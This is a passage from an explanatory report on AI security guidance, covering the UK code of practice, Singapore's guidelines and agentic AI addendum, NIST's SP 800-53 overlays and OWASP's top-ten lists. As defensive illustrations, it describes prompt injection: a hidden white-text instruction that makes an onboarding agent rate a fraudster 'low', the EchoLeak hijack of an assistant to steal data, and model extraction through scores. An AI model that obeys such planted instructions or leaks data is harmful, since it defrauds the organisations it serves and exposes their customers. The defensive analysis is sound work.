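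The government had little data on costs. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about this, 62% expected the requirements to have financial or other effects on them and 15% did not, but very few gave figures. The government argued that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may well be true for a bank, but it is less obvious for a small charity whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours. In a later presentation, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the AI industry's support to "reasonable/proportionate requirements".

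A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who is using it. The draft required developers to tell users about additional functions in a model and let them opt out, which respondents said would be difficult for open-source developers. The government replaced this with a requirement for system operators to inform users about security updates, since operators are more likely to know who their users are. The code also says that some provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models, but leaves the details to the implementation guide.

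The government dropped red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would, mainly because the methods were immature. Respondents pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for it, so two companies could both claim to have done it after very different amounts of work. The final code still requires security testing and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The lack of settled methods may also explain why the code only recommends monitoring a model's internal states, although the government doesn't give a reason.

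Small firms got more guidance but no exemptions. The same 49 provisions apply to companies of any size, except where a provision covers something the company doesn't do. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* warned that the controls might be difficult for smaller or less mature organisations, especially start-ups that produce AI tools for clients. Those start-ups can skip recommendations to save money, but they must meet every requirement that applies to them if they want to tell their clients that they follow the code.

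## How does an organisation choose among optional controls?

Singapore's guidance contains no requirements, so an organisation that wants to follow it has to decide which controls to use. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are a short set of general principles, from training staff to disposing of old models. The agency published them with a Companion Guide, a menu of practical controls compiled with AI and security practitioners. It describes the menu as "not prescriptive" on its web page for the pair, *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024). On 17 June 2026 the agency added version 1.0 of an addendum on AI agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

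In the talk *Securing AI systems*, Loh (2025), the agency's lead consultant for AI security, counted 14 principles in the Guidelines and 51 controls in the Companion Guide. The principles are meant to be "evergreen", while the agency expects to keep changing the controls. The agency says it doesn't prescribe any of the controls because organisations use AI in very different ways and the field is still developing.

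The agency has been slightly inconsistent about what it wants organisations to do. In the Guidelines, it strongly encourages them to "consider" the principles. A company could follow that advice by considering all 14, even if it then rejected ten. In its press release, *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the agency strongly encourages organisations to "adopt" the Guidelines.

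Singapore's documents address "system owners", meaning organisations that use AI or are considering doing so. Most of them would be system operators under the UK code, and some would also be developers.

### Four steps

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends that system owners choose their controls in four steps:

1. Assess the security risks to the AI system.
2. Decide which risks to address first, based on how serious they are and what resources are available.
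3. Choose controls, for example from the Companion Guide, and implement them.
4. Evaluate the residual risk, and either accept it or reduce it further.

According to Loh, an organisation can use its existing risk management process for steps 1, 2 and 4. This makes the method easy to adopt, because a hospital that already has a risk register and a committee to review it doesn't need new ones for its chatbot. But an old risk form may have the wrong questions on it. It probably covers who can log in and what data the system holds, but not who wrote the text that the model reads, which matters most for indirect prompt injection. The agency also suggests repeating the assessment more often than for conventional software, since an AI system's behaviour can change when its data or model changes.

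Loh illustrated step 3 with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The owner marks each control "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and writes down how the chatbot implements it. Loh's sample covers five of the 51 controls, all marked "yes". Some entries refer to the chatbot's model card, a document that describes the model, its data and its tests.

| Control in the Companion Guide | What the owner of the example chatbot did |
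|---|---|
| 2.1.2 Use data, models and libraries from trusted sources | Took data from official websites and subscribed to a trusted cloud provider |
| 2.2.3 Consider model hardening | Wrote a system prompt that sets boundaries for the answers |
| 3.3.2 Benchmark and test models before use | Tried standard questions, problematic inputs and complex questions |
| 4.1.1 Monitor inputs for attacks | Installed a gateway that detects and filters prompt injection |
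| 4.2.2 Ensure human oversight of outputs where viable | Had the system manager review the logs regularly for odd answers |

Unlike ETSI's guide, the form has separate answers for "no" and "not applicable". This is useful because it distinguishes a company that has decided against a control from one that has nothing to apply it to.

A "yes" is harder to interpret. Model hardening usually means making the model more resistant to attack, such as by training it on examples of attacks. But the chatbot's owner only wrote instructions for it in a system prompt. Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads the Singapore chapter of the software security group OWASP, spoke after Loh at the same event and warned that nobody should use a system prompt as a security control. By Wong's standard, the second row should probably be a "no".

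The controls support one another. Suppose attackers send the chatbot 1,000 malicious prompts. If the gateway stops 95% of them, 50 reach the model. If the system prompt makes the model refuse 80% of those, ten succeed. The real number is likely to be higher, because a prompt subtle enough to get past the gateway may also be better than average at fooling the model. If the model refused only half of the 50, then 25 would succeed, and the manager would have to find them in the logs after the chatbot had answered.

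For a chatbot that only answers questions about public documents, detecting a bad answer a few days later is usually good enough, but an agent that can send money needs faster detection.

### What an agent can do, and who decides

The addendum links an agent's risks to its capabilities. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends mapping the agent's workflow, including the data and tools it uses at each step, to find where an attacker could get in. An agent that can read outside documents could come across malicious instructions. If it can also send email, it could leak what it has read, and if it can run code, it could damage the computer it runs on.

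Capabilities can be much more dangerous in combination. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can only summarise them is reasonably safe, though it may produce a misleading summary. An agent that can make payments but takes instructions only from the finance director is also reasonably safe, as long as nobody steals the director's password. An agent that can both read strangers' emails and make payments might pay a stranger who emails it a request for money.

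The addendum also grades systems by autonomy, from level 0 to level 3. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a scale with the same numbering, which defines the levels by how much of the workflow the model controls:

| Level | How the system works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to a model | A tool summarises a contract |
| 1 | The system makes several calls in an order that its designer fixed | A tool translates a contract, then summarises the translation |
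| 2 | The model makes choices at points that the designer fixed | The model decides whether to send the contract to a lawyer |
| 3 | The model plans its own steps, changes the plan and decides when to stop | An agent investigates the other party to the contract with whatever tools it finds useful |

The level mainly affects how predictable the system is. At level 1, the workflow has only one path. At level 2, a system with three yes-or-no decisions has at most eight paths, few enough for an engineer to examine them all. At level 3, an agent that has five tools and takes six steps could use the tools in 15,625 (5⁶) different sequences, and it may take many more than six steps.

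A system at a higher level can pose less risk than one at a lower level. For example, a level 3 agent that searches a museum's own catalogue and can't change anything is less dangerous than a level 1 system that reads invoices and pays them automatically. An organisation that set its priorities by level alone would spend its money on securing the catalogue agent before the invoice system.

### Taint tracing

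To find the dangerous combinations, the addendum uses taint tracing, a method from ordinary software security. An engineer marks as tainted all data that an outsider could have written or altered, then follows it through the workflow. Anything the system produces from tainted data is also tainted. The engineer looks for places where tainted data can influence a sensitive action, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending out private information.

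In ordinary software, a program can often make untrusted data safe to use by checking it. If a web form asks for a quantity and the program accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 99, an attacker can't use that field to send a command.

Language models make this harder because they don't reliably separate instructions from the text they process. If an agent reads ten documents and a stranger wrote one of them, the engineer has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, including its plans. Asking a second model to check the text for malicious instructions helps, but that model reads the same text, so an attacker may be able to fool it too.

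A fixed format is more dependable. Suppose a model reads a letter from a stranger, and the program that receives the model's output accepts only a two-letter country code. The stranger can't pass an instruction to the next step in two letters, but may be able to make the model return the wrong country, so the company should verify the country if anything important depends on it.

At levels 0 to 2, an engineer can trace taint along every path. At level 3, it is more practical to assume that the agent is tainted once it reads anything from outside, and to restrict what it can do from then on. The American business chamber AmChamSG (2026) welcomed taint tracing in its comments on the draft addendum, but asked for more guidance on it.

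### From 21 controls to a shortlist

A table in the addendum lists 21 numbered controls, with the threat each one addresses, the component it protects, the party responsible for it and an example. The agency advises system owners to consider the baseline controls first and then add controls for each of the agent's capabilities.

An organisation can use the component column to set aside controls for components its agent doesn't have. The threat column then shows whether a remaining control deals with a risk the organisation found in step 1. If a serious risk has no matching control, the organisation needs to look for one elsewhere, since 21 controls can't cover everything an agent might do.

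Organisations need to take more care with the examples. One might describe a company that requires staff to approve every payment over $500. That limit would make little sense for a jeweller whose average order is $2,000, or for a café that never spends more than $200 at a time, but both could still have a person approve unusually large payments.

Starting with the baseline prevents the common mistake of concentrating on exotic attacks and neglecting ordinary ones. For example, former employees who still have the password to an agent's control panel can control the agent without using prompt injection.

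### Opening accounts at a bank

Automated client onboarding, in which an agent helps to accept new customers, is one of the addendum's practical examples. Others include coding assistants and fraud detection. To see how the method works, take a hypothetical bank in Singapore that receives 2,000 applications for business accounts each month. It wants an agent to handle most of them, and it starts by mapping the workflow and marking the taint:

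| Step | Where the taint comes from | What an attacker could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant uploads a form, a passport and company papers | The applicant | Nothing yet |
| 2. A model extracts the details | The uploaded files | Wrong details in the bank's records |
| 3. The agent looks up the company in the official register and searches the web | Web pages and parts of the register | A false impression of the company |
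| 4. The agent writes a summary and rates the applicant's risk | Steps 2 and 3 | A low rating for a fraudster |
| 5. The agent opens the account or refers the application to staff | The summary and rating | An account for a fraudster |
| 6. The agent emails the applicant, using the customer database | Everything above | A leak of other customers' data |

The official register is in the third row because people choose their own company names and write their own business descriptions. The bank can trust the register to report accurately what the company filed, but a fraudster could have filed a description that contains instructions for an AI agent.

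Every step after the upload is tainted, so the bank can't use taint alone to decide where to spend its money. The most dangerous steps are 5 and 6, where tainted data can trigger an action that is hard to undo. For instance, an applicant could write in white text on a white page that the bank has already completed its checks and that the rating should be "low". A person wouldn't see the sentence, but the model would read it.

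The bank first considers having staff review every application that the agent rates as medium or high risk. The trace shows that this would fail, because the hidden sentence changes the rating used to select applications for review. The attacker can therefore avoid the review that was meant to stop the attack.

Instead, the bank uses an ordinary program to choose which applications go to staff. The program compares names with the sanctions list, checks the company's age and ownership against the register, and doesn't use the agent's rating. The agent can't open an account unless the program or a member of staff has approved it.

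After the baseline controls, such as restricted access, logs and tests before release, the bank chooses these for each capability:

- **Reading documents:** conventional text-recognition software reads the passport, and a program checks the dates and numbers. This software can't follow instructions. The bank uses a language model only for the company papers, whose layout varies too much for simpler software.
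- **Searching the web:** the bank removes this capability and subscribes to a news archive. A fraudster can easily create a web page, but would find it much harder to place an article in a newspaper.
- **Opening accounts:** besides requiring approval, the bank limits transfers out of a new account to S$1,000 in the first month.
- **Sending email:** the agent fills in a fixed template and can read only the current applicant's record.

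The change to passport reading follows the Guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. They advise system owners to weigh security when they choose a model, so the most capable model is sometimes the wrong choice.

The bank also records what it has left out:

| Control left out | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox for running code | The agent can't run code | If it gets a tool that can |
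| Identity checks between agents | There is only one agent | If the bank adds another |
| Checks on long-term memory | The agent starts afresh with each application | If the supplier adds memory |
| Further training against prompt injection | The bank rents the model and can't change its weights | If it switches to a model it can train |
| Staff review of every application | It would take too much time | If fraud increases |

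The first three controls do not apply, and leaving them out adds no risk. The fourth would be useful, but only the supplier can carry it out. The bank could carry out the fifth but has decided not to, so this decision needs the best justification.

A review takes 15 minutes, so reviewing all 2,000 applications would take 500 hours a month. The program sends 400 of them to staff, which takes 100 hours. The bank also reviews a random 5% of the other 1,600, or 80 applications, which takes another 20 hours. This saves the bank 380 hours a month, but it accepts a risk that it can roughly estimate.

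Suppose a gang submits ten fraudulent applications that all get past the program. The chance that staff see at least one of them in the random sample is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The gang would more likely than not get all ten accounts, but the transfer limit would let it move at most S$10,000 out of them in the first month. Somebody senior at the bank has to decide whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the bank could double the sample to 10%, which would raise the chance to 65% and take another 20 hours a month.

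### When the software belongs to somebody else

The bank could map the workflow because it built the system, but many organisations will buy such a system as a service. If the bank had done so, it would see the page where applicants upload their files and the page that shows the vendor's decisions. It might not know which models the vendor uses, what they read or whether the hidden sentence in a PDF could reach the model that rates the applicant.

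At the meeting where Loh spoke, Wong told buyers of closed language models that they are "at the mercy of the LLM service vendor" for weaknesses in the supply chain. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore nevertheless advises system owners to ensure that suppliers follow security policies and recognised international standards, or to manage the risk another way. A large bank may be able to insist that suppliers comply, but a dental practice with four employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract or go without the software.

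The addendum's responsible-party column helps show who has to do what. It is most useful for exposing controls that the buyer and vendor each assumed the other was handling. A vendor named as responsible may still not do the work, so the buyer needs evidence that the control is in place, or has to count the missing control as residual risk.

For the onboarding service, the work might divide like this:

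| Task | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Keep applicants' text away from sensitive tools | Designs the workflow | Asks for a diagram and test results |
| Limit access to customer records | Supports narrow permissions | Grants only the permissions that the service needs |
| Log what the system does | Records the agent's steps | Gets the right to see the logs, and records what it sends and receives |
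| Check decisions | Explains what each decision was based on | Runs its own program before opening an account |
| Manage changes | Announces new models and tools in advance | Repeats its tests and risk assessment |

Logging is one task that the bank and its provider may each leave to the other. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore points out that outside providers may not log inputs, for privacy reasons, and suggests that system owners might want to do it themselves. If the bank learns only after an attack that its provider doesn't log inputs, it will have no record of the document that caused the attack.

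Even without a diagram, the bank can trace the taint more crudely by treating the whole service as a single step. Because the service reads strangers' documents, all of its output is tainted. The bank can then restrict what the service can read and check its decisions before acting on them. Its most important controls from the previous case, the separate program and the limit on transfers, work just as well with a bought service because they don't depend on what happens inside the agent.

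The bank can also test the service from outside, if the contract allows it. It could upload an application with a hidden instruction to include the word "heron" in the summary. If "heron" appears, the service follows instructions from applicants' documents, and the bank has a serious problem to raise with the vendor. If the word doesn't appear, the bank learns much less, because a different wording might have worked.

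Edge controls are weaker when the service is deeply connected to the buyer's files. In one of Wong's examples, an intern asks an AI office assistant to write a sample financial report based on the latest one approved by the chief financial officer. If the assistant can search every file in the company and doesn't check what the intern is allowed to see, it may reveal confidential figures even though the intern hasn't attacked anything. The company can test for this by putting a harmless made-up figure in a restricted file and asking the assistant for it from an intern's account. If the assistant reveals the figure and the vendor won't fix the problem, the company should disconnect the restricted files, even though this makes the assistant less useful.

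### A free menu or a fixed minimum?

The best argument for making controls optional is that organisations differ so much. A rule that staff must approve every action would suit an agent that transfers money, but would make a coding assistant that takes 400 small steps an hour almost useless. The hypothetical bank had good reasons for leaving out controls on code and memory, and requiring them would have taken money away from reviewing applications. A list of optional controls is also easier to change when someone invents a better control.

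However, an organisation also pays for the controls it chooses. A company could write a training policy, make an inventory, mark 46 of the 51 controls "yes" and leave out the five expensive ones. A customer who compared its total with a competitor's 30 could easily pick the less secure product.

An honest, diligent company might also choose badly. The agency says the four steps are for "protecting the things you care about the most", but a company may care less about harm to other people. Suppose an onboarding system has a 10% chance each year of leaking applicants' passports. A leak would cost the company S$50,000 and the applicants S$500,000, and a control that prevents it costs S$20,000 a year. The company's own expected loss is S$5,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the control out. With the applicants' losses included, the expected loss is S$55,000 a year, so the control is worth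 buying.

Careful risk assessment doesn't solve this problem, because the company has assessed its own risk correctly. The company has to choose to count the applicants' losses, or someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to require it to.

A fixed minimum would help most with controls that nearly every system needs and whose absence mainly hurts outsiders. Restricting access to personal data, keeping logs and limiting an agent's permissions are strong candidates. A minimum would help less with controls such as memory checks or approval for each action, whose value depends on the system's design. The addendum advises organisations to consider baseline controls first, which partly serves the purpose of a minimum, but a company that considers the baseline and rejects it has still followed the advice.

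The agency seems to see the menu of optional controls as only part of its approach. Loh said it aims to raise the general level of security through guidelines and to secure higher-risk uses by adapting controls to the requirements of particular sectors. This division makes sense because a florist's chatbot can do little damage if its owner chooses controls poorly, while a bank that handles 2,000 applications a month can harm many people who had no say in its choices.

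## How are existing control catalogues adapted to AI?

NIST is adapting a catalogue of controls that many American organisations already use for ordinary software, whereas Singapore's cyber agency wrote a new menu of controls for AI. The main reason, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, is that the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure it runs on. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) gave another reason in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a presentation of the project. They described existing guidelines as "often very high-level" and saw a need for ones that people can assess consistently.

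### The catalogue and its baselines

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Each control belongs to a family, such as access control (AC) or system and communications protection (SC), and has a number within that family. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, which means giving every user and program only the access it needs. A number in brackets marks an enhancement to a base control. SC-07 is boundary protection, which covers traffic in and out of a system, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop information from leaking out.

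Each control has a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Many requirements contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, has a blank for how often to scan, so a bank might write "every day" and a small library "every month".

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, offers three security baselines as starting points. The low baseline is for systems where a security failure would do limited harm, the moderate baseline for serious harm, and the high baseline for severe or catastrophic harm. An organisation rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest rating decides the baseline. For example, an employer that uses software to screen job applications might rate confidentiality as moderate, because the system holds thousands of CVs, and availability as low,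 because staff could read the CVs themselves for a few days. The employer would then start from at least the moderate baseline.

### What an overlay can change

The baselines depend on how much harm a failure would do, and take no account of what kind of system it is. An overlay fills that gap with a set of additions and adjustments for one kind of system, industry or environment. Any group can write one, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev. It can make five kinds of change:

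| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add a control | Include SC-07(10), which is not in the moderate baseline |
| Remove a control | Drop a control on wireless access for a system without wireless hardware |
| Fill in a parameter | Scan for vulnerabilities after every significant change to the model |
| Reword a requirement | Replace "users" with "users and AI agents" |
| Expand the discussion | Explain what least privilege means for the program that trains a model |

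The second and fourth examples are hypothetical, and the others come from NIST's work on AI. NIST's AI overlays are optional, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The outline for predictive AI

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first AI overlay, on predictive AI. It described three steps for developing the overlay:

1. Map the attacks in the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
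2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have, which NIST takes to be the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls for particular uses.

Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated the mapping with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a trained model. They matched it to 11 controls from the general catalogue, including least privilege, software integrity checks and supply-chain controls. An organisation would then compare this list with the controls it has in place. A control it uses elsewhere may not yet cover the AI system. For example, a company might check the integrity of all its software every night but leave out the folder where it keeps its models.

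NIST tailors the overlay for two uses. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and automatically creates work orders for repairs. In recruitment, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening. Either model may run on the organisation's own computers or on a supplier's. The organisation keeps updating the maintenance model with records of the maintenance that equipment needed, and the recruitment model with the results of interviews and hires.

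The recruitment model is much easier to attack, because anyone can send it a CV. A candidate who tricks the model into offering an interview may also influence its next version, since the employer trains it on the outcome. One candidate would have little effect, but a group sending hundreds of similar CVs might have more. Someone attacking the maintenance model in the same way would first have to tamper with the sensors or get into the company's network.

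### Two controls, field by field

Each control in the outline follows the same template. These are the entries for least privilege and for preventing exfiltration, which means the unauthorised removal of information:

| Field | AC-06, Least Privilege | SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes | No |
| Life cycle phases | Continuous | Deployment and maintenance |
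| Assumptions | The organisation's general access system may also cover the AI system | Ordinary IT measures may be enough during development, but a deployed model could leak information as people use it |
| Parameters | None set | None set |
| Requirement | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Discussion | Covers programs, training pipelines and AI agents as well as people | Covers leaks about the model and its training data, and how to test for them |
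| Relevant attacks | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Privacy attacks, such as extraction |

The first field shows whether the control should already be in place. AC-06 (least privilege) should be, so the organisation needs to extend it to the new system. The life cycle field shows when to do this. Least privilege applies throughout the life cycle, and NIST expects permissions to change as the system moves through it. For example, an engineer who needs ten years of sensor data to train the maintenance model probably doesn't need that data once the model is running.

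The assumption about the general access system saves work, because a factory can create accounts for its AI programs in the same place as its staff accounts. In the discussion, NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that makes predictions and the program that monitors the model, each with access only to specific data, models and computing resources.

Suppose the factory follows this advice. The training pipeline can read old sensor data and save new versions of the model. The prediction service can read the current model and create work orders. The monitoring program can only read. An attacker who takes over the prediction service could send technicians to the wrong machines, but couldn't replace the model with a corrupted version. If all three programs shared an account, the attacker could do both, and the logs wouldn't show which program had taken each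 action.

The final field links the control to the attacks that justify it. When money is short, a manager who wants to drop a control can see which attacks would become easier.

SC-07(10), which covers preventing exfiltration, is not in the moderate baseline, so a typical organisation would have to add it. For ordinary software, preventing exfiltration mostly means watching for files that leave the network. A model can also leak information through its normal outputs, so NIST concentrates on the phases after deployment.

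Suppose a recruitment firm hosts a screening model and sells access to employers. A competitor signs up as a customer, submits 5,000 invented CVs and uses the scores to train its own copy of the model. No file leaves the firm's network, and the traffic looks like normal business. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101), so the competitor could learn up to about 33,000 bits. If the firm returned only "interview" or "reject", the competitor could learn at most 5,000 bits, one per CV, and might need more than six times as many CVs to make an equally good copy. The firm would have to weigh this protection against giving honest customers less information.

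The discussion of SC-07(10) recommends testing for such leaks, including leaks that an attacker makes easier by feeding data into the model. NIST quotes its own taxonomy: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". A tester could submit most of a real past applicant's details, vary the rest and see whether the scores reveal which version was in the training data. NIST says the frequency of these tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but doesn't specify one.

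### How new is AI security?

The outline has full entries for 11 controls. NIST doesn't reword any of their requirements, and for ten of them it changes only the discussion. For RA-05, it also fills in the parameter for when organisations should scan for vulnerabilities: when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on their own risk assessment.

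This supports NIST's view that controls for AI will be largely similar to those for other software. If AI needed a completely different kind of security, at least a few of the old requirements would probably not apply to it. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the requirements are very general. "Give everyone only the access they need" applies equally well to a payroll clerk and an AI agent, even though it is much harder to work out what an agent needs.

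The count also understates the new work, because six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate baseline. These six include preventing exfiltration, threat modelling by developers, and quality metrics that a model should meet before deployment. The controls already existed, but an organisation that used only the moderate baseline may never have applied them. NIST lists another 48 controls that it might include, so the final overlay could be several times as long as the sample.

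Putting the new material in the discussion also makes it easier to ignore, because assessors check whether an organisation meets the requirement, and the discussion is only there to explain it. A firm that blocks suspicious file transfers and tests its firewall could plausibly pass an assessment of SC-07(10) while its model reveals training data in its answers. An assessor who hadn't read the overlay carefully might not ask about the model. NIST could make this risk harder to miss by rewording the requirement to mention model outputs, which the template allows.

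Predictive AI is also probably the easiest case for reusing old controls. Under SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking input for system commands, much as programmers check web form entries for malicious database commands. This works reasonably well for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but would work much less well for a chatbot, because an instruction to a language model can be any ordinary sentence. The overlays for generative AI and agents may therefore need more than extra discussion of existing controls. NIST seems open to this, since it asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

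### The planned volumes

NIST plans five overlay use cases: predictive AI, generative AI, single AI agents, groups of agents that work together, and AI developers. It intends to publish them in a series of reports numbered IR 8605, with both agent use cases in the same volume:

| Volume | Subject | Planned content |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | How the overlays work and what they assume |
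| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Predictive maintenance and recruitment |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Adapting and using models that produce text or other content |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Controls for organisations that build AI |
| IR 8605D | AI agents | Single agents and multi-agent systems |

The generative AI use case covers staff who use a language model for work such as summarising documents and analysing data. The model might look things up in the company's own files, on the web or both. For developers, NIST wants to match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in two of its earlier documents, one on secure software development for generative AI and one on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. A developer could then see which of its existing controls cover those practices.

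The project is behind schedule. NIST originally hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it postponed the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the quarter ending 30 June 2026 and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST was still drafting both in May, according to one of its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the January outline was still the latest technical document on NIST's project page.

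The order of publication is also a problem because agents come last, so organisations that already use them have to adapt the general controls themselves in the meantime. Starting with predictive AI did, however, let NIST test its method on a simpler kind of system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received over 500 responses when it asked the public about agent security, and these will inform the agent overlay. An overlay or profile specifically for agents was among the most common requests, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

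### Outcomes and controls

NIST is also adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds advice on AI to each outcome in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks by people who use AI. The overlays cover only the first area.

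For example, the outcome PR.AA-01, under "protect", is that the organisation manages identities and credentials for its authorised users, services and hardware. For AI, NIST advises giving each system a unique, traceable identity. It then refers readers to 14 controls in SP 800-53, which are more specific about how to manage accounts and verify identities.

A hospital's board could use the profile to require that staff be able to trace everything its AI systems do. Its engineers could use the controls to set up the accounts, and learn from the overlay's discussion of AC-06 that the training pipeline and the prediction service need separate ones. An auditor could easily check the list of accounts but would have trouble testing the board's requirement directly. The requirement is still useful, because even correctly configured accounts don't make an action traceable if the logs don't record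 which account took it.

The December 2025 draft of the profile gave each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). It received more than 1,400 comments, many of them complaints that the priorities were unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), NIST said it would prefer to remove them, because a hospital and a shop have different priorities and today's urgent AI measures may soon be routine. It also worried that a low priority could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but removing the priorities would leave an inexperienced organisation with a long list of outcomes and little idea where to begin.

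Commenters also disagreed about how much of AI security is new. Where the draft had no special advice on AI, it said that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST gave the example of encrypting a model's weights, which works the same way as encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that ordinary controls don't fully address some features of language models, such as their exposure to prompt attacks and to the theft or extraction of their weights. Both sides can be right, since encryption protects the file that contains the weights but doesn't stop someone from copying the model's behaviour through its answers. NIST would prefer to say instead that it found no considerations specific to AI. It then wouldn't have to define "standard" practices, but it would still take the new phrase to mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems, within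 the level of risk the organisation accepts.

In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project page is now called, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Who already has the baseline?

The main advantage of reusing SP 800-53 is that much of the work is already done. NIST has published procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53A, so an auditor who knows how to check least privilege on a payroll system can use the same procedure on a maintenance model, with some extra questions. Organisations also already have staff, software and records for these controls. NIST plans to release the finished overlays in several data formats, which should make them easier to load into existing compliance tools. An organisation with the moderate baseline would already have five of the 11 sample controls, so it could concentrate on extending those and adding the other six.

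This advantage depends on the organisation already having the baseline. NIST assumes that it has a security programme, a stated risk tolerance, controls for its other systems, a process for monitoring them and some familiarity with SP 800-53. A federal agency or a large bank probably has all of this, but a six-person recruitment start-up probably doesn't. If the start-up has one shared password for its cloud account, advice to fit the AI system into its general access system would be of little use.

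The start-up could ignore the baseline and pick a few controls from the overlay, but it could then end up with enhancements that lack the controls they build on. NIST may list an enhancement without its base control because it assumes the organisation already has the base control. If the start-up adopted SC-07(10) alone, it might test whether its model leaks information but leave the database of CVs open to the internet. ETSI's guide is easier for such a firm to use because it describes what a small organisation can do for many of its provisions.

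The moderate baseline may also be wrong for larger organisations. A model that predicts failures in a shop's refrigerators may need less protection, and one that predicts failures in aircraft engines may need more. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked reviewers for other ways to identify the controls an organisation should already have.

NIST could improve the entry for each control by naming the other controls it depends on. The template already has an "Assumptions" field for this, but the entry for SC-07(10) doesn't mention SC-07.

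## What does industry guidance add?

Organisations that use AI agents are still waiting for NIST's overlay for these agents, but industry groups have published detailed advice in three main kinds of document. Threat lists rank dangers and suggest ways to reduce them. Attack knowledge bases record how attackers behave and link each method to defences. Control catalogues break security into items that an auditor can check one at a time.

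### Threat lists

The best-known threat lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that also publishes a top ten of flaws in web applications. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. The risks, in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are:

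| Rank | Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or library from outside has a flaw |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
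| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone overloads the service or runs up huge costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | People rely on false answers |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users get to see the system prompt or other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the searchable store of documents that a chatbot consults |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it |

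Hundreds of security experts contributed to the list. In the OWASP (2026) press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that no earlier edition had compared the experts' ranking with extensive records of actual incidents. According to OWASP, this edition draws on thousands of incidents.

The ranking wasn't based on data alone. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The experts may be overestimating an attack they find interesting, but incident records probably also undercount it. If hidden text in an email makes an office assistant leak a contract, the company will notice the leak but may never find the email. It would then report a disclosure of sensitive information, which is the second risk on the list.

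Bargury thinks expert opinion and incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. It rose from sixth place in 2025 to third, according to ReversingLabs, a software security firm.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. It tied the first three entries to past incidents. The first is agent goal hijack, with the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a way of stealing data. The second is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively, and the third is the abuse of identities and privileges.

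A top ten is easy to read and remember, which is probably the main reason so many people use it. But it leaves out the risk in eleventh place, however close the vote was, and one company's risks may rank very differently from the average company's. For example, a charity whose chatbot can't take any actions has little reason to worry about excessive agency, but misinformation could be its biggest problem.

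### Attack knowledge bases

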